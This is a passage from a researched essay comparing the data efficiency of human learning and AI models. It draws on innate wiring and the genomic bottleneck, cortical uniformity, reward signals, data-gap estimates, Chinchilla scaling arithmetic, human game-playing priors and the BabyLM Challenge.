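Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate and that natural selection has compressed it into the genome as wiring rules, so he does not take the arithmetic to mean that newborns start out nearly blank. Colts walk within hours of birth and spiders hunt from the start. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different length and complexity, and a pup raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the way its biological parents do. Innate behaviour helps animals survive and reproduce. If one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, while its competitor starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive that month, and it will breed sooner.

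Learning is useful when the environment changes too fast for the genome to adapt. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Zador thinks innate and learned parts usually combine this way. When young rats first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, immediately start to form a map of the space, but the rats have to form a new map for each new place. He suspects that children learn language quickly for a similar reason. He attributes their speed mainly to this inherited structure, not to a learning algorithm that engineers have yet to discover.

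The animal examples support only part of that. A mouse that digs the right burrow without practice doesn't need to learn the skill, which is different from learning it quickly. Zador calls people an outlier because they probably spend longer learning than any other animal. They also learn skills like driving and programming, which are too recent for natural selection to have built in. To explain those, innate structure would have to speed up the learning of things that no ancestor did.

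Zador and three colleagues tested part of this idea with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used a small network as the "genome" of a larger one. They gave every neuron in the larger network a label of zeros and ones. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generates the whole larger network. The researchers trained the larger network briefly on a task, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting connections as well as it could, and used it to generate a new larger network. They repeated this cycle 500 times for handwritten digits, then measured how well a newly generated network performed before any training of its own.

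| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs in ten classes | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | up to about 3,500 times | close to fully trained | doubles its starting score |
| A simulated running cheetah | 4.9 times | close to fully trained | often tumbles or slides instead of running |

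A network with random connections scores about 10 percent on either image task. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections for the digits, the score fell to that level, so performance depended on which neurons the code connected and how strongly. A code of only 613 numbers generated a network that recognised almost four digits in five.

This makes it believable that a genome could hold a lot of skill, but the brain would need about 600,000-fold compression, far more than these experiments achieved. The tasks were also easy, and trained networks are so redundant that engineers can often delete 90 percent of their connections with little loss. The method also adjusts the "genome" using what each generation learned, as in Lamarck's theory of evolution. Natural selection doesn't work this way, and the researchers acknowledge that this part of their method is biologically unrealistic.

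The compressed code gave the photograph network a better start, but from there the network improved no faster than a randomly connected network that had reached the same score. This was the most interesting result for data efficiency, because it means the code saved only the examples needed to reach that starting score. Shuvaev and colleagues say they were surprised, and they treat good initial performance and fast learning as two processes that can occur separately.

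Inherited structure did help with new tasks when they were similar enough. A network that started from the compressed photograph code learned to read house numbers after one pass through the training images instead of about 20. The code worked as well as a copy of every connection in the trained network, although it was 92 times smaller. The layers nearest the input, which pick up general features of images, carried over best, and reusing only the last two layers made learning slower than a random start. Starting from a code for handwritten digits also slowed learning to recognize pictures of clothing. The simulated cheetah adapted faster to a 50 percent increase in gravity when it started from a compressed code than from a full copy, because the compression had kept it from learning odd tricks such as gliding on its back.

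These results fit the theory of universal prediction, in which earlier knowledge saves data only to the extent that the old and new subjects share structure. If human learning works the same way, natural selection could have supplied very general features of space, objects and other people, which would help with driving. It is less clear what natural selection could have supplied that would help with algebra.

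### How uniform the cortex is

The strongest biological case for a single learning mechanism comes from the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles much of perception, planning and language. In the 1970s the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle argued that the cortex has much the same structure everywhere. Byrnes describes it as some 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, that start with random connections. If that is right, the areas for sight, sound and speech differ mostly in the data they receive.

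Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* collects experiments that support this. In 2000 a team rerouted nerves from the eyes of ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex developed cells that respond to edges at particular angles, as visual cortex normally does, and the animals could use it to see. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, and brain scans showed that they process the echoes largely in what is usually visual cortex. In people blind from birth, the same region can take over reading braille or understanding words.

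So a piece of cortex doesn't have a fixed function. But the rewired ferrets didn't see as well as ordinary ones. Cannell suspects the crude surgery was the cause, though visual cortex may also come with some adjustments for vision. Zador, who accepts a common basic circuit, notes that auditory cortex has its own idiosyncrasies. Sight, sound and touch also have a lot in common, since their signals mostly change smoothly in space and time. A mechanism that handles all three might still be poorly suited to other kinds of data. These experiments concern what cortex can learn, so they don't settle how much experience it needs.

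The opposing evidence starts with the fact that the same brain areas appear in the same places in almost everybody. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* relies most on face recognition. Damage to one small region can leave adults unable to tell faces apart while they still recognise other objects, a condition called prosopagnosia or face blindness. Very rarely, people have the reverse problem and recognise faces but not objects. The essay argues that these abilities shouldn't fail separately if one general mechanism recognised everything.

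Separate failures don't require separate algorithms, though. A uniform learner has to store what it learns about faces somewhere, and damage there would destroy that knowledge and spare the rest. The areas could end up in the same places in everyone because the nerves that carry signals to them follow inherited routes. Face blindness from birth is harder to explain this way, and so is infants' ability to tell faces apart soon after birth. Both suggest that the brain evolved to treat faces specially in some way, even if most of the detail is learned.

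The essay also cites perceptual narrowing. Six-month-old babies recognise monkey faces about as well as human ones, but nine-month-olds do better with human faces. In a study of white infants, three-month-olds recognised faces from all the racial groups tested, while nine-month-olds recognised only faces from their own group. The author takes this as evidence against a general algorithm for perception. It looks at least as much like evidence for one, because a learner with limited capacity should get better at what it sees every day at the expense of what it never sees. There is no obvious reason why an inherited face-recognition program would specialise in the faces an infant happens to see.

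Older structures beneath the cortex could reconcile the two pictures. The superior colliculus, for example, is a second visual system that detects motion, threats and face-like patterns with little or no learning. It could direct a baby's eyes to faces from the first day, giving the cortex plenty of faces to learn from. So a person could have an innate interest in faces without an innate program in the cortex for recognising them.

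How much of the brain is devoted to uniform learning algorithms depends on whether one measures volume or genetic instructions. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* quotes Byrnes's estimate that more than 90 percent of the brain by volume exists only to run algorithms that learn from scratch. But the rest may require most of the instructions. Marblestone reports in *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, that a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Repeating a standard unit 100 million times takes few instructions, while each special circuit needs its own. The number of cell types is only a rough guide to how much of the genome each region uses, and when Patel asked how many base pairs the innate circuits take up, Marblestone said he didn't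 know.

The question is still open mainly because nobody can write down the cortical algorithm. Byrnes says that dozens of theories of the cortex's layers contradict one another, and that simulations based on them are unimpressive. Marblestone raises the possibility that each area of cortex learns to predict any part of its input from any other part, such as sights from sounds or causes from effects, whereas a language model mainly predicts what comes next. This would let the brain learn many things from one experience, and so need less data. He stresses that this is a guess, and that the brain might do it with methods close to those engineers already use.

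### What separates people from chimpanzees

Byrnes also argues that evolution had little time to build complicated new organs, since humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor roughly six million years ago, or about 250,000 generations. Yet people with a single brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which resembles anything our ancestors did on the savannah. The natural explanation is that evolution modestly changed a mechanism that was already general. Marblestone agrees that the genetic difference is small, and compares it to building a network with eight layers instead of six.

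This limits the size of the last step, but the brain that evolution modified could still have been very complicated. Zador takes this view. The basic organisation of the neocortex, the part of the cortex that expanded most in our ancestors, was already in place about 100 million years ago, and he sees no evidence that people use any basic principle that mice lack. He therefore expected the step from mouse to human to be small, and suggested that AI researchers try to match a mouse first. Language models have since become good at abstract work without first matching a mouse's physical skills, so machines don't have to follow evolution's order. For the same reason, it is risky to infer from the short history of human reasoning that machines will acquire human-like learning just as suddenly.

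The obvious candidate for what changed is an increase in the number of neurons. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who developed a method for counting brain cells, argued in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. It has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of its size. Extra neurons add less weight to primate brains than to rodent brains. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 11 times heavier, while a rodent brain with ten times as many is about 35 times heavier. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people do, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and an elephant's cortex has only about a third as many as ours.

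These counts favour Cannell's view that the human brain is a standard design with more capacity. Patel asked Marblestone whether the primates' better packing meant the cortex had improved, and Marblestone thought it might, perhaps through changes in folding or in the properties of neurons. But people share that improvement with monkeys, so it can't explain how people differ from chimpanzees. Brain size is also an imperfect explanation, because people have had brains of about the present size for a few hundred thousand years and had no farms for nearly all that time.

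The cultural account explains this delay. According to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others, human societies discover things that no individual could work out, such as a ten-step treatment that makes a poisonous bean edible. People try things over many generations and copy what seems to work. On this view, the decisive change was that humans became good at learning from each other. If so, farming and rockets took billions of people thousands of years to develop, and are poor evidence about how quickly one brain learns.

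Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues tested this account in 2007 in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same battery of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who were too young for school. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool, and others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying the solution to a problem. If people differed from apes only in having more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds. They did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks they were right about 74 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the apes. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to open a tube containing a reward. The children tended to copy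 the method, while the apes tried to smash the tube or pull out the contents with their teeth.

That pattern fits a special ability for social learning better than a general advantage already complete at age two, but it is less decisive than it looks. The experimenters were human, so the apes had to read the gestures of another species. The apes were also older on average, so a child who matched an older chimpanzee at handling objects may have learned faster. A general advantage could also take longer than two and a half years to appear.

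Even if culture explains most of what people have achieved, it doesn't explain why they need far less data than language models, which also learn from human culture. Something in a child's brain must make better use of an explanation or a demonstration. Byrnes adds that children do more than copy, since deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one among themselves. He takes this as a sign that brains learn differently from models that imitate text. Pinker would presumably take it as a sign of an inherited capacity for language, and the example alone isn't enough to show which interpretation is right.

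### Whether evolution's main product was a set of rewards

Marblestone suspects that the brain's advantage comes from how it measures success, and that AI researchers have been looking elsewhere. Engineers usually train a network with one simple measure of success, such as how well it predicts the next word. He thinks evolution produced many specific measures, which train different parts of the brain and switch on at different ages. Squirrels and people have similarly structured cortexes, but young squirrels find acorns interesting and babies find faces interesting, so they learn different things.

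He takes the details from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem, made up mainly of the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, and a steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and produces rewards, reflexes and other training signals. These have to respond to things that evolution never encountered, and Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how they can. A small dark shape rushing at someone's skin makes them flinch, without any learning. A group of neurons, which he calls a Thought Assessor, learns to predict the flinch from whatever is active in the cortex. Since the cortex also represents the word "spider", hearing that there is a spider on their back can then trigger the same reaction. The genome only has to specify the crude trigger and the predictor.

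Signals like these could also save data. Marblestone cites a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues of how infants might learn about hands. The model starts with an innate detector for events in which one thing makes another move, and labels whatever caused the movement as a probable hand. People tend to look towards hands, so the model can learn to judge where someone is looking. An infant who can judge this can work out what an adult is talking about. A very small innate rule thus gives an infant thousands of labels without a teacher.

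This would solve the genome puzzle. Patel observed that a reward function might take one line of code, so the genome could hold a thousand of them in very little space. At 50 characters a line, they would fill 50 kilobytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the genome. Studies of animals also provide some support. When a young songbird practises alone, dopamine neurons in its brain respond according to how close each note comes to its tutor's song, and the bird largely shuts this feedback off when it sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that train different compartments of their learning centre. These findings show that brains use specialised training signals, but they fall well short of showing that such signals account for human data efficiency. Marblestone himself calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details".

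Byrnes and Marblestone also disagree about which part of the brain's design matters most. Byrnes thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is "basically the secret sauce of human intelligence", while the subtitle of Patel's interview with Marblestone describes the brain's reward functions as the secret sauce. If Byrnes is right, an engineer who found the cortical algorithm would have most of what fast learning requires, and the rewards would mainly determine the system's goals. If Marblestone is right, a copy of the cortex with a crude reward might learn slowly or learn the wrong things, so the engineer would also have to find a long list of training signals. The design could still be short to describe, but it would involve more than one mechanism.

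Driving is a hard case for Marblestone. A commenter on *We need a field of reward function design* granted that reward functions affect data efficiency but doubted that they explain much of why people learn to drive in about 30 hours. He gave more weight to evolved vision and movement, years of everyday experience, and roads that engineers have designed around human abilities. Evolution could still have made small children want to run, throw things and watch where others are going, even though it can't have produced a reward for staying in lane. By 17 they would then have practised most of what driving requires, and the 30 hours don't include those years of practice.

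## How large the data gap between humans and machines is

People have years of experience before their first driving lesson, which complicates any comparison between human and machine learning. The simplest comparison ignores that experience and counts only words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 210 million words by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million. He thinks frontier models, the most capable models of the day, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

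Ten trillion training tokens is 50,000 times the human count of 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", but a millionfold difference would require 200 trillion tokens. Among the companies that publish their training totals, Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3, both roughly 200,000 times the human count.

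Patel's human figure is, if anything, too high. Frank (2023), a psychologist who studies how children learn language, gives a million words a month as a soft upper bound on what a child hears. At that rate, a person would hear 60 million words by age five and about 200 million by 20. Patel points out that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer. Halving the human figure would only double the ratio of machine to human data, which matters little when the ratio is already in the hundreds of thousands.

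A more important problem with comparing word counts is that people and models end up with different abilities. A frontier model can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, and it predicts the next word of a text much better than people do. Some of its training text goes toward breadth that no person has. A fair comparison of data efficiency has to measure how many words each needs to reach the same level of skill, which total word counts don't show.

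### Learning to drive

Driving is a better test in this respect, because people and machines learn roughly the same skill. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. He accepts that 16 years of physical experience also count, but says the total is still roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times less than the data Waymo and Tesla have needed.

We can check this roughly. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's software has driven about 10 billion miles under customers' supervision. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 333 million for Tesla.

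| Human experience counted | Waymo's road hours | Tesla's road hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of lessons | 330,000 times as many | 17 million times as many |
| 16 years awake | 70 times as many | 3,600 times as many |

Patel's range therefore fits Tesla but is too high for Waymo, unless we include the billions of miles that Waymo's software has driven in simulation. Miles driven are also only a rough measure of training data, because most miles are uneventful and a company may train on a small selection of them. Both companies also need software that is much safer than a 17-year-old who has just passed the driving test.

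Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with a fleet's entire mileage, but he thinks a fair comparison would still favour people. No known general-purpose learning algorithm can be taught to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years of videos, games and books. If one could, he argues, someone would have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

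One possible explanation is that the resulting network would be too big for a car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, while a brain has over 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes rejects this explanation, but carmakers have little reason to train a network they couldn't install, so the fact that nobody has trained one is weaker evidence than he suggests.

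### Counting what people see and touch

A child usually knows what a cup is before learning the word for it. A model trained only on text has to work out the word's meaning from the words around it. If sights and sounds contribute much to learning a language, we should include them when we count the data a human learns from.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, made this argument in 2024. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old would have taken in 10¹⁵ bytes, compared with 2 × 10¹³ bytes for text that would take a person 170,000 years to read. His later figures, given in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, are about 10¹⁴ bytes both for all the text on the internet and for what a four-year-old has seen.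 His text estimate rose fivefold and his visual estimate fell tenfold, which reduced the ratio from 50 to one.

Measurements of the retina support the lower visual figure. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from cells in guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human eye, which has about a million nerve fibres, sends the brain around 10 million bits a second. That is 10 bits a second per fibre, while LeCun's 2024 figure implies 80. Our two eyes see nearly the same scene. If the second eye adds only a fifth to the total, a 12-year-old would have received 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes, over some 200 million waking seconds. If a token carries about four bits of information, 40 trillion tokens of text contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the child's visual input is about 15 times as large.

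On this count people get more data than machines do. But the estimate reduces text to its information content while leaving in most of the repetition in what people sense, such as a child seeing the same kitchen thousands of times. Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood amounts to much less, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If we take 10 billion and 100 billion as the limits, models still get 100 to 10,000 times as much data as people.

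Patel's estimate implies that a person takes in between 26 and 260 tokens per second, while the retinal estimate implies three million, at four bits per token. Nobody knows how much of the visual signal a brain can learn from, so no count that includes vision can be very precise.

Patel observes that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and concludes that human intelligence doesn't come from billions of sensory tokens. Byrnes makes the same argument with deafblind people. He believes that sight accounts for more than 99 percent of sensory data, and sight and hearing together for more than 99.5 percent, though he says he hasn't checked these figures. Helen Keller lost both senses at 19 months and went on to earn a university degree.

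IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports LeCun's reply that blind children get their data through touch. If Byrnes's percentages are right, a deafblind child's remaining senses deliver at most about 10¹³ bits by the age of 12. That is less than a tenth of the text corpus, but still thousands of times more than the words a child of that age has encountered. So deafblind people show that learners can do without nearly all of the data in LeCun's estimate, but not that they could do without physical experience altogether.

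Byrnes also points out that if we count what people see, we should count the images that frontier models train on. Most developers don't publish how many images they use, so the comparison would become even less certain.

### Changing what the learner knows

Researchers can test directly how much earlier experience helps people by making it useless. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, using a small game in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people who had no instructions finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 actions. Another 40 played the same game with textures that hid what everything was, and took two minutes and 6,500 actions. A learning program that got extra reward for exploring needed around four million actions for either version. The textures made little difference to the program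 because it had no expectations about objects such as ladders. It needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did in the first version and 600 times as many in the second.

The main experiment used a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. A new group of 120 people played each version. Every version had the same layout and the same shortest solution.

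| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Background textures hide which surfaces can support the player | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
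| As with the background textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues about objects hidden together | 20 minutes | 40 |

The players' routes show how they used what they already knew. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 did when both were drawn as plain blocks. In the hardest version, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the people who gave up were the slower ones, the true average is above 20 minutes.

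Hiding the clues made people about 11 times slower, a much smaller factor than their advantage over the learning program in the small game. The rest of that advantage may not come from a much better learning algorithm, because the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played earlier versions hundreds of times. The experiment therefore gives only a minimum for how much prior knowledge contributes. It can't give a ratio between people and machines for the larger game, because that game was too hard for the learning programs.

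Losing the broadest assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating or that similar things behave alike, hurt players more than losing the meaning of a key or a spike. Infants also acquire the broad assumptions first. They have a basic notion of objects at about two months and sort things by similarity at three to five months, but they recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. This fits the idea that a genome with limited capacity could supply a few general assumptions that greatly reduce the data needed later.

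People's assumptions can also make them play worse. In another small game, players went straight to a princess and never found the rewards hidden elsewhere, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the reverse and built human-like concepts into a program called EMPA. It assumes from the start that a game contains kinds of objects, that some of them move or chase others, that things happen when objects touch, and that the game ends when certain objects are gone. As it plays, it looks for the set of rules that best explains what has happened so far. It plans how to touch kinds of objects it hasn't touched yet, and simulates future moves using its current best guess at the rules.

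The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. Every object was a plain coloured block, so players couldn't recognise anything. People usually finished within 1,000 actions. The researchers scored efficiency by combining how many levels a player won with how quickly. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. DDQN, a standard deep-learning program with none of these concepts, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two and hadn't finished the others after a million.

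Universal prediction theory helps explain how this is possible. For a game with ten kinds of objects, EMPA chooses among more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ sets of rules, but specifying one takes only about 125 bits. In a game without chance, an ideal predictor that gave each of these sets equal weight at the start would make at most 125 wrong predictions before it found the right rules. EMPA's built-in concepts spared it nearly everything else that DDQN had to learn from experience.

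Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that EMPA had a great deal of help. It received a list of objects, positions and contacts instead of a picture. The designers had also written all the games in the language that EMPA uses for its guesses, so the correct rules were always among those it could guess. Even with the right concepts, EMPA failed many of the games when the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random moves. DDQN moves almost at random for longer than most people needed to finish, so it was bound to do badly. The experiment shows that the right assumptions, together with good exploration and planning, can be enough for human-like speed in simple worlds, but it doesn't show where people get their assumptions or how a machine could acquire ones that work outside such games.

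### How much data a bigger model could save

Patel also considers the possibility that machines need so much data because they are small. He estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters and the brain about 100 trillion synapses. Larger models do learn more from each token, and we can calculate how much data this could save from a formula by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and fitted their loss (how badly they predict the next token) to

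loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. People call this the Chinchilla law, after a model the same team then trained to test their conclusions.

Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. With a fixed budget, making a model 1 percent larger means training it on about 1 percent less data. The extra size cuts the second term by α percent, and the missing data raises the third by β percent. At the best balance these changes cancel out, so

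α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same condition with calculus. A model that satisfies it is compute-optimal, meaning no other split of the same computation between model size and data would give a lower loss.

Now call the data term *d*. The condition makes the size term (β/α) × *d*, so the two add up to (1 + β/α) × *d*. In an infinitely large model the size term is zero. Such a model can reach the same loss with a data term that is 1 + β/α times as large. The data term grows only slowly as *D* shrinks, in proportion to 1/*D*^β, so the amount of data can fall by a factor of

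(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, this is 1.84 to the power of 3.51, or about 8.5. So Patel's claim that infinite size would save a factor of about ten is roughly right for a compute-optimal model.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original constants were somewhat wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants give a slightly smaller saving, as does a fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that used another body of text and assumed equal exponents.

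| Fit | α | β | Most data that infinite size saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 7.1 times |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the corrected law, an infinitely large model would need about 200 billion tokens to match it, still 1,000 times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood. A model 20 times the size of a compute-optimal one, Patel's ratio between a brain and a frontier model, would need about a quarter as much data as the compute-optimal one.

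The saving in data is larger for models trained on more than the compute-optimal amount. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that companies deliberately train many models on far more data than this because a small model is cheaper to run. Such a model's small size limits its performance more than its lack of data does. For a model trained on ten times the optimal amount, the corrected law implies that an infinitely large model could match it with about 29 times less data. Companies may therefore have chosen some of the enormous training sets in the word count more to reduce the cost of serving customers than because models couldn't learn from less.

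These numbers all extrapolate far beyond the models that anyone has trained. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law predicts large runs less accurately the more their computation exceeds that of the runs used to fit it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training results and looked for versions of the law that fit at least as well as the one the standard procedure produces. When they extended these versions to 300 times the largest computation in the data, the computation implied for the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Poor fitting caused part of this disagreement, but in an artificial example, two versions within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

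The saving depends mostly on β. If α and β are equal, the saving is a factor of 2^(1/β), which is 4 when β is 0.5 and 32 when β is 0.2. A factor of 10,000 would require a β of about 0.075, far below any of the fitted values. So under this law, a bigger model almost certainly can't close the gap in the number of words.

Patel may be right to conclude that humans are on a different scaling curve, but the law describes one way of training one kind of network and can't set a limit for other learners. Its constants come from training transformers to predict text without repeating any of it, and a different procedure can produce different constants. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), for example, reached the same loss with about a fifth of the data by using a different recipe. The law doesn't apply to Solomonoff's predictor, whose total error has a fixed limit. The law also measures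 average prediction error, which doesn't necessarily track how many examples a trained model needs for a new task.

### How much of the gap is left

Counted in words, models train on 50,000 to 500,000 times as much data as humans receive. Patel's own allowance for the senses reduces that ratio to between 100 and 10,000, and under the retinal estimate humans receive more data than models. Making a compute-optimal model infinitely large would divide the ratio by seven or eight, leaving it between about 12 and 1,400 after Patel's sensory correction.

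Prior knowledge could account for much of that, but we can't simply divide by Dubey's factor of 11 too. People learn many of their assumptions by looking at and handling things, so the correction for sensory input already includes some of the same learning. The factor also comes from a single game and measures playing time, while the other corrections are for the amount of data that goes into a broad education.

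The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much early experience and inherited assumptions speed up later learning. If they explain human speed, a machine with equally good ones should learn new skills about as fast as a person does. Patel thinks pretrained models already contradict this, since they have read more than any person and still need many expert examples for each new skill. Someone who thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons can answer that reading isn't equivalent to the experience of growing up, and that these models are still much smaller than a brain. To decide between these views, researchers would have to give a brain-sized network the sights, sounds and touch of one childhood, then count how many lessons it needs to learn to drive.

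## Experiments that raise data efficiency

Nobody has run that experiment. Researchers have run many smaller ones, in which they give a system a fixed amount of data and look for ways to make it learn more from that data. These bear on bundling because we can check how much data each method saved, how much computation it used instead, and whether the learner became more broadly capable.

### Training on as many words as a child hears

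The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition to train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a second track. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2025) points out that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text and still do worse than people on many tests.

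In the third round, which ended in November 2025, a model could go through its text up to ten times. The best entries were good at grammar. One test checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The entries were weaker at tasks that need more understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and stayed below human scores on these even after extra training on up to 10,000 examples of each task.

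The organisers looked into replacing this extra training with prompts, but found that models trained on so little text don't reliably learn from a prompt. According to earlier work they cite, the parts of a network that make this possible develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and BabyLM models stop at a billion words, counting repeats. So a BabyLM model needs far less text than a frontier model to learn grammar from scratch, but it learns much less efficiently from the text in its prompt.

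Better training methods help. GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 round, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Trained on the same 100 million words, it scored 63.0 on the language tasks, compared with 55.4 for a small GPT-2 trained in the ordinary way. But in 2025 no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat it, and the best scored 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, a model whose training focused on the missing words it predicted least well scored 58.3, one point above GPT-BERT.

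*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the BabyLM rules limit words and passes over the text but not computation. In 2024, entries that used more computation did better, and some of that computation went into extra passes. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) that the organisers then limited entries to ten passes, partly because children don't hear the same input hundreds of times. Under that limit, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and scores in the text-only tracks. At this scale, a better design can reduce the data needed without requiring a large amount of computation.

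Entrants could also add pictures or feedback from a larger model. Gul and colleagues report that none of the 2025 entries with pictures beat the organisers' own baselines, and none of those with feedback beat the best text-only entries. The picture result is only weak evidence against the idea that models need so much text mainly because they lack a child's other senses. Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling objects, and the organisers supplied the pictures as ready-made numerical codes, which may have held the models back.

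The fourth round adds Dutch and Chinese, and its workshop takes place in late October 2026. A separate Chinese competition finished in July with 18 teams. According to *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), a different system won each of the competition's three tracks, which covered language understanding, similarity to human language processing, and knowledge of Chinese characters. All three winners were models designed to analyse text rather than write it.

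### Spending computation instead of text

AI companies may soon face a similar shortage of data on a much larger scale. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a Stanford paper, cites estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by about 3 percent a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. The researchers therefore limited their training data to 200 million tokens and asked how good a model could get with unlimited computation.

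Making the model bigger and going through the text repeatedly helps for a while, but eventually the model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The team found two remedies. One was weight decay, which keeps pulling every parameter towards zero, so that the model retains only patterns that the data keep supporting. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. The other was to train several models on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different ordering of the text, and average their predictions. This helps because a single model tends to use only some of the useful features in the data, and separately trained models miss different ones.

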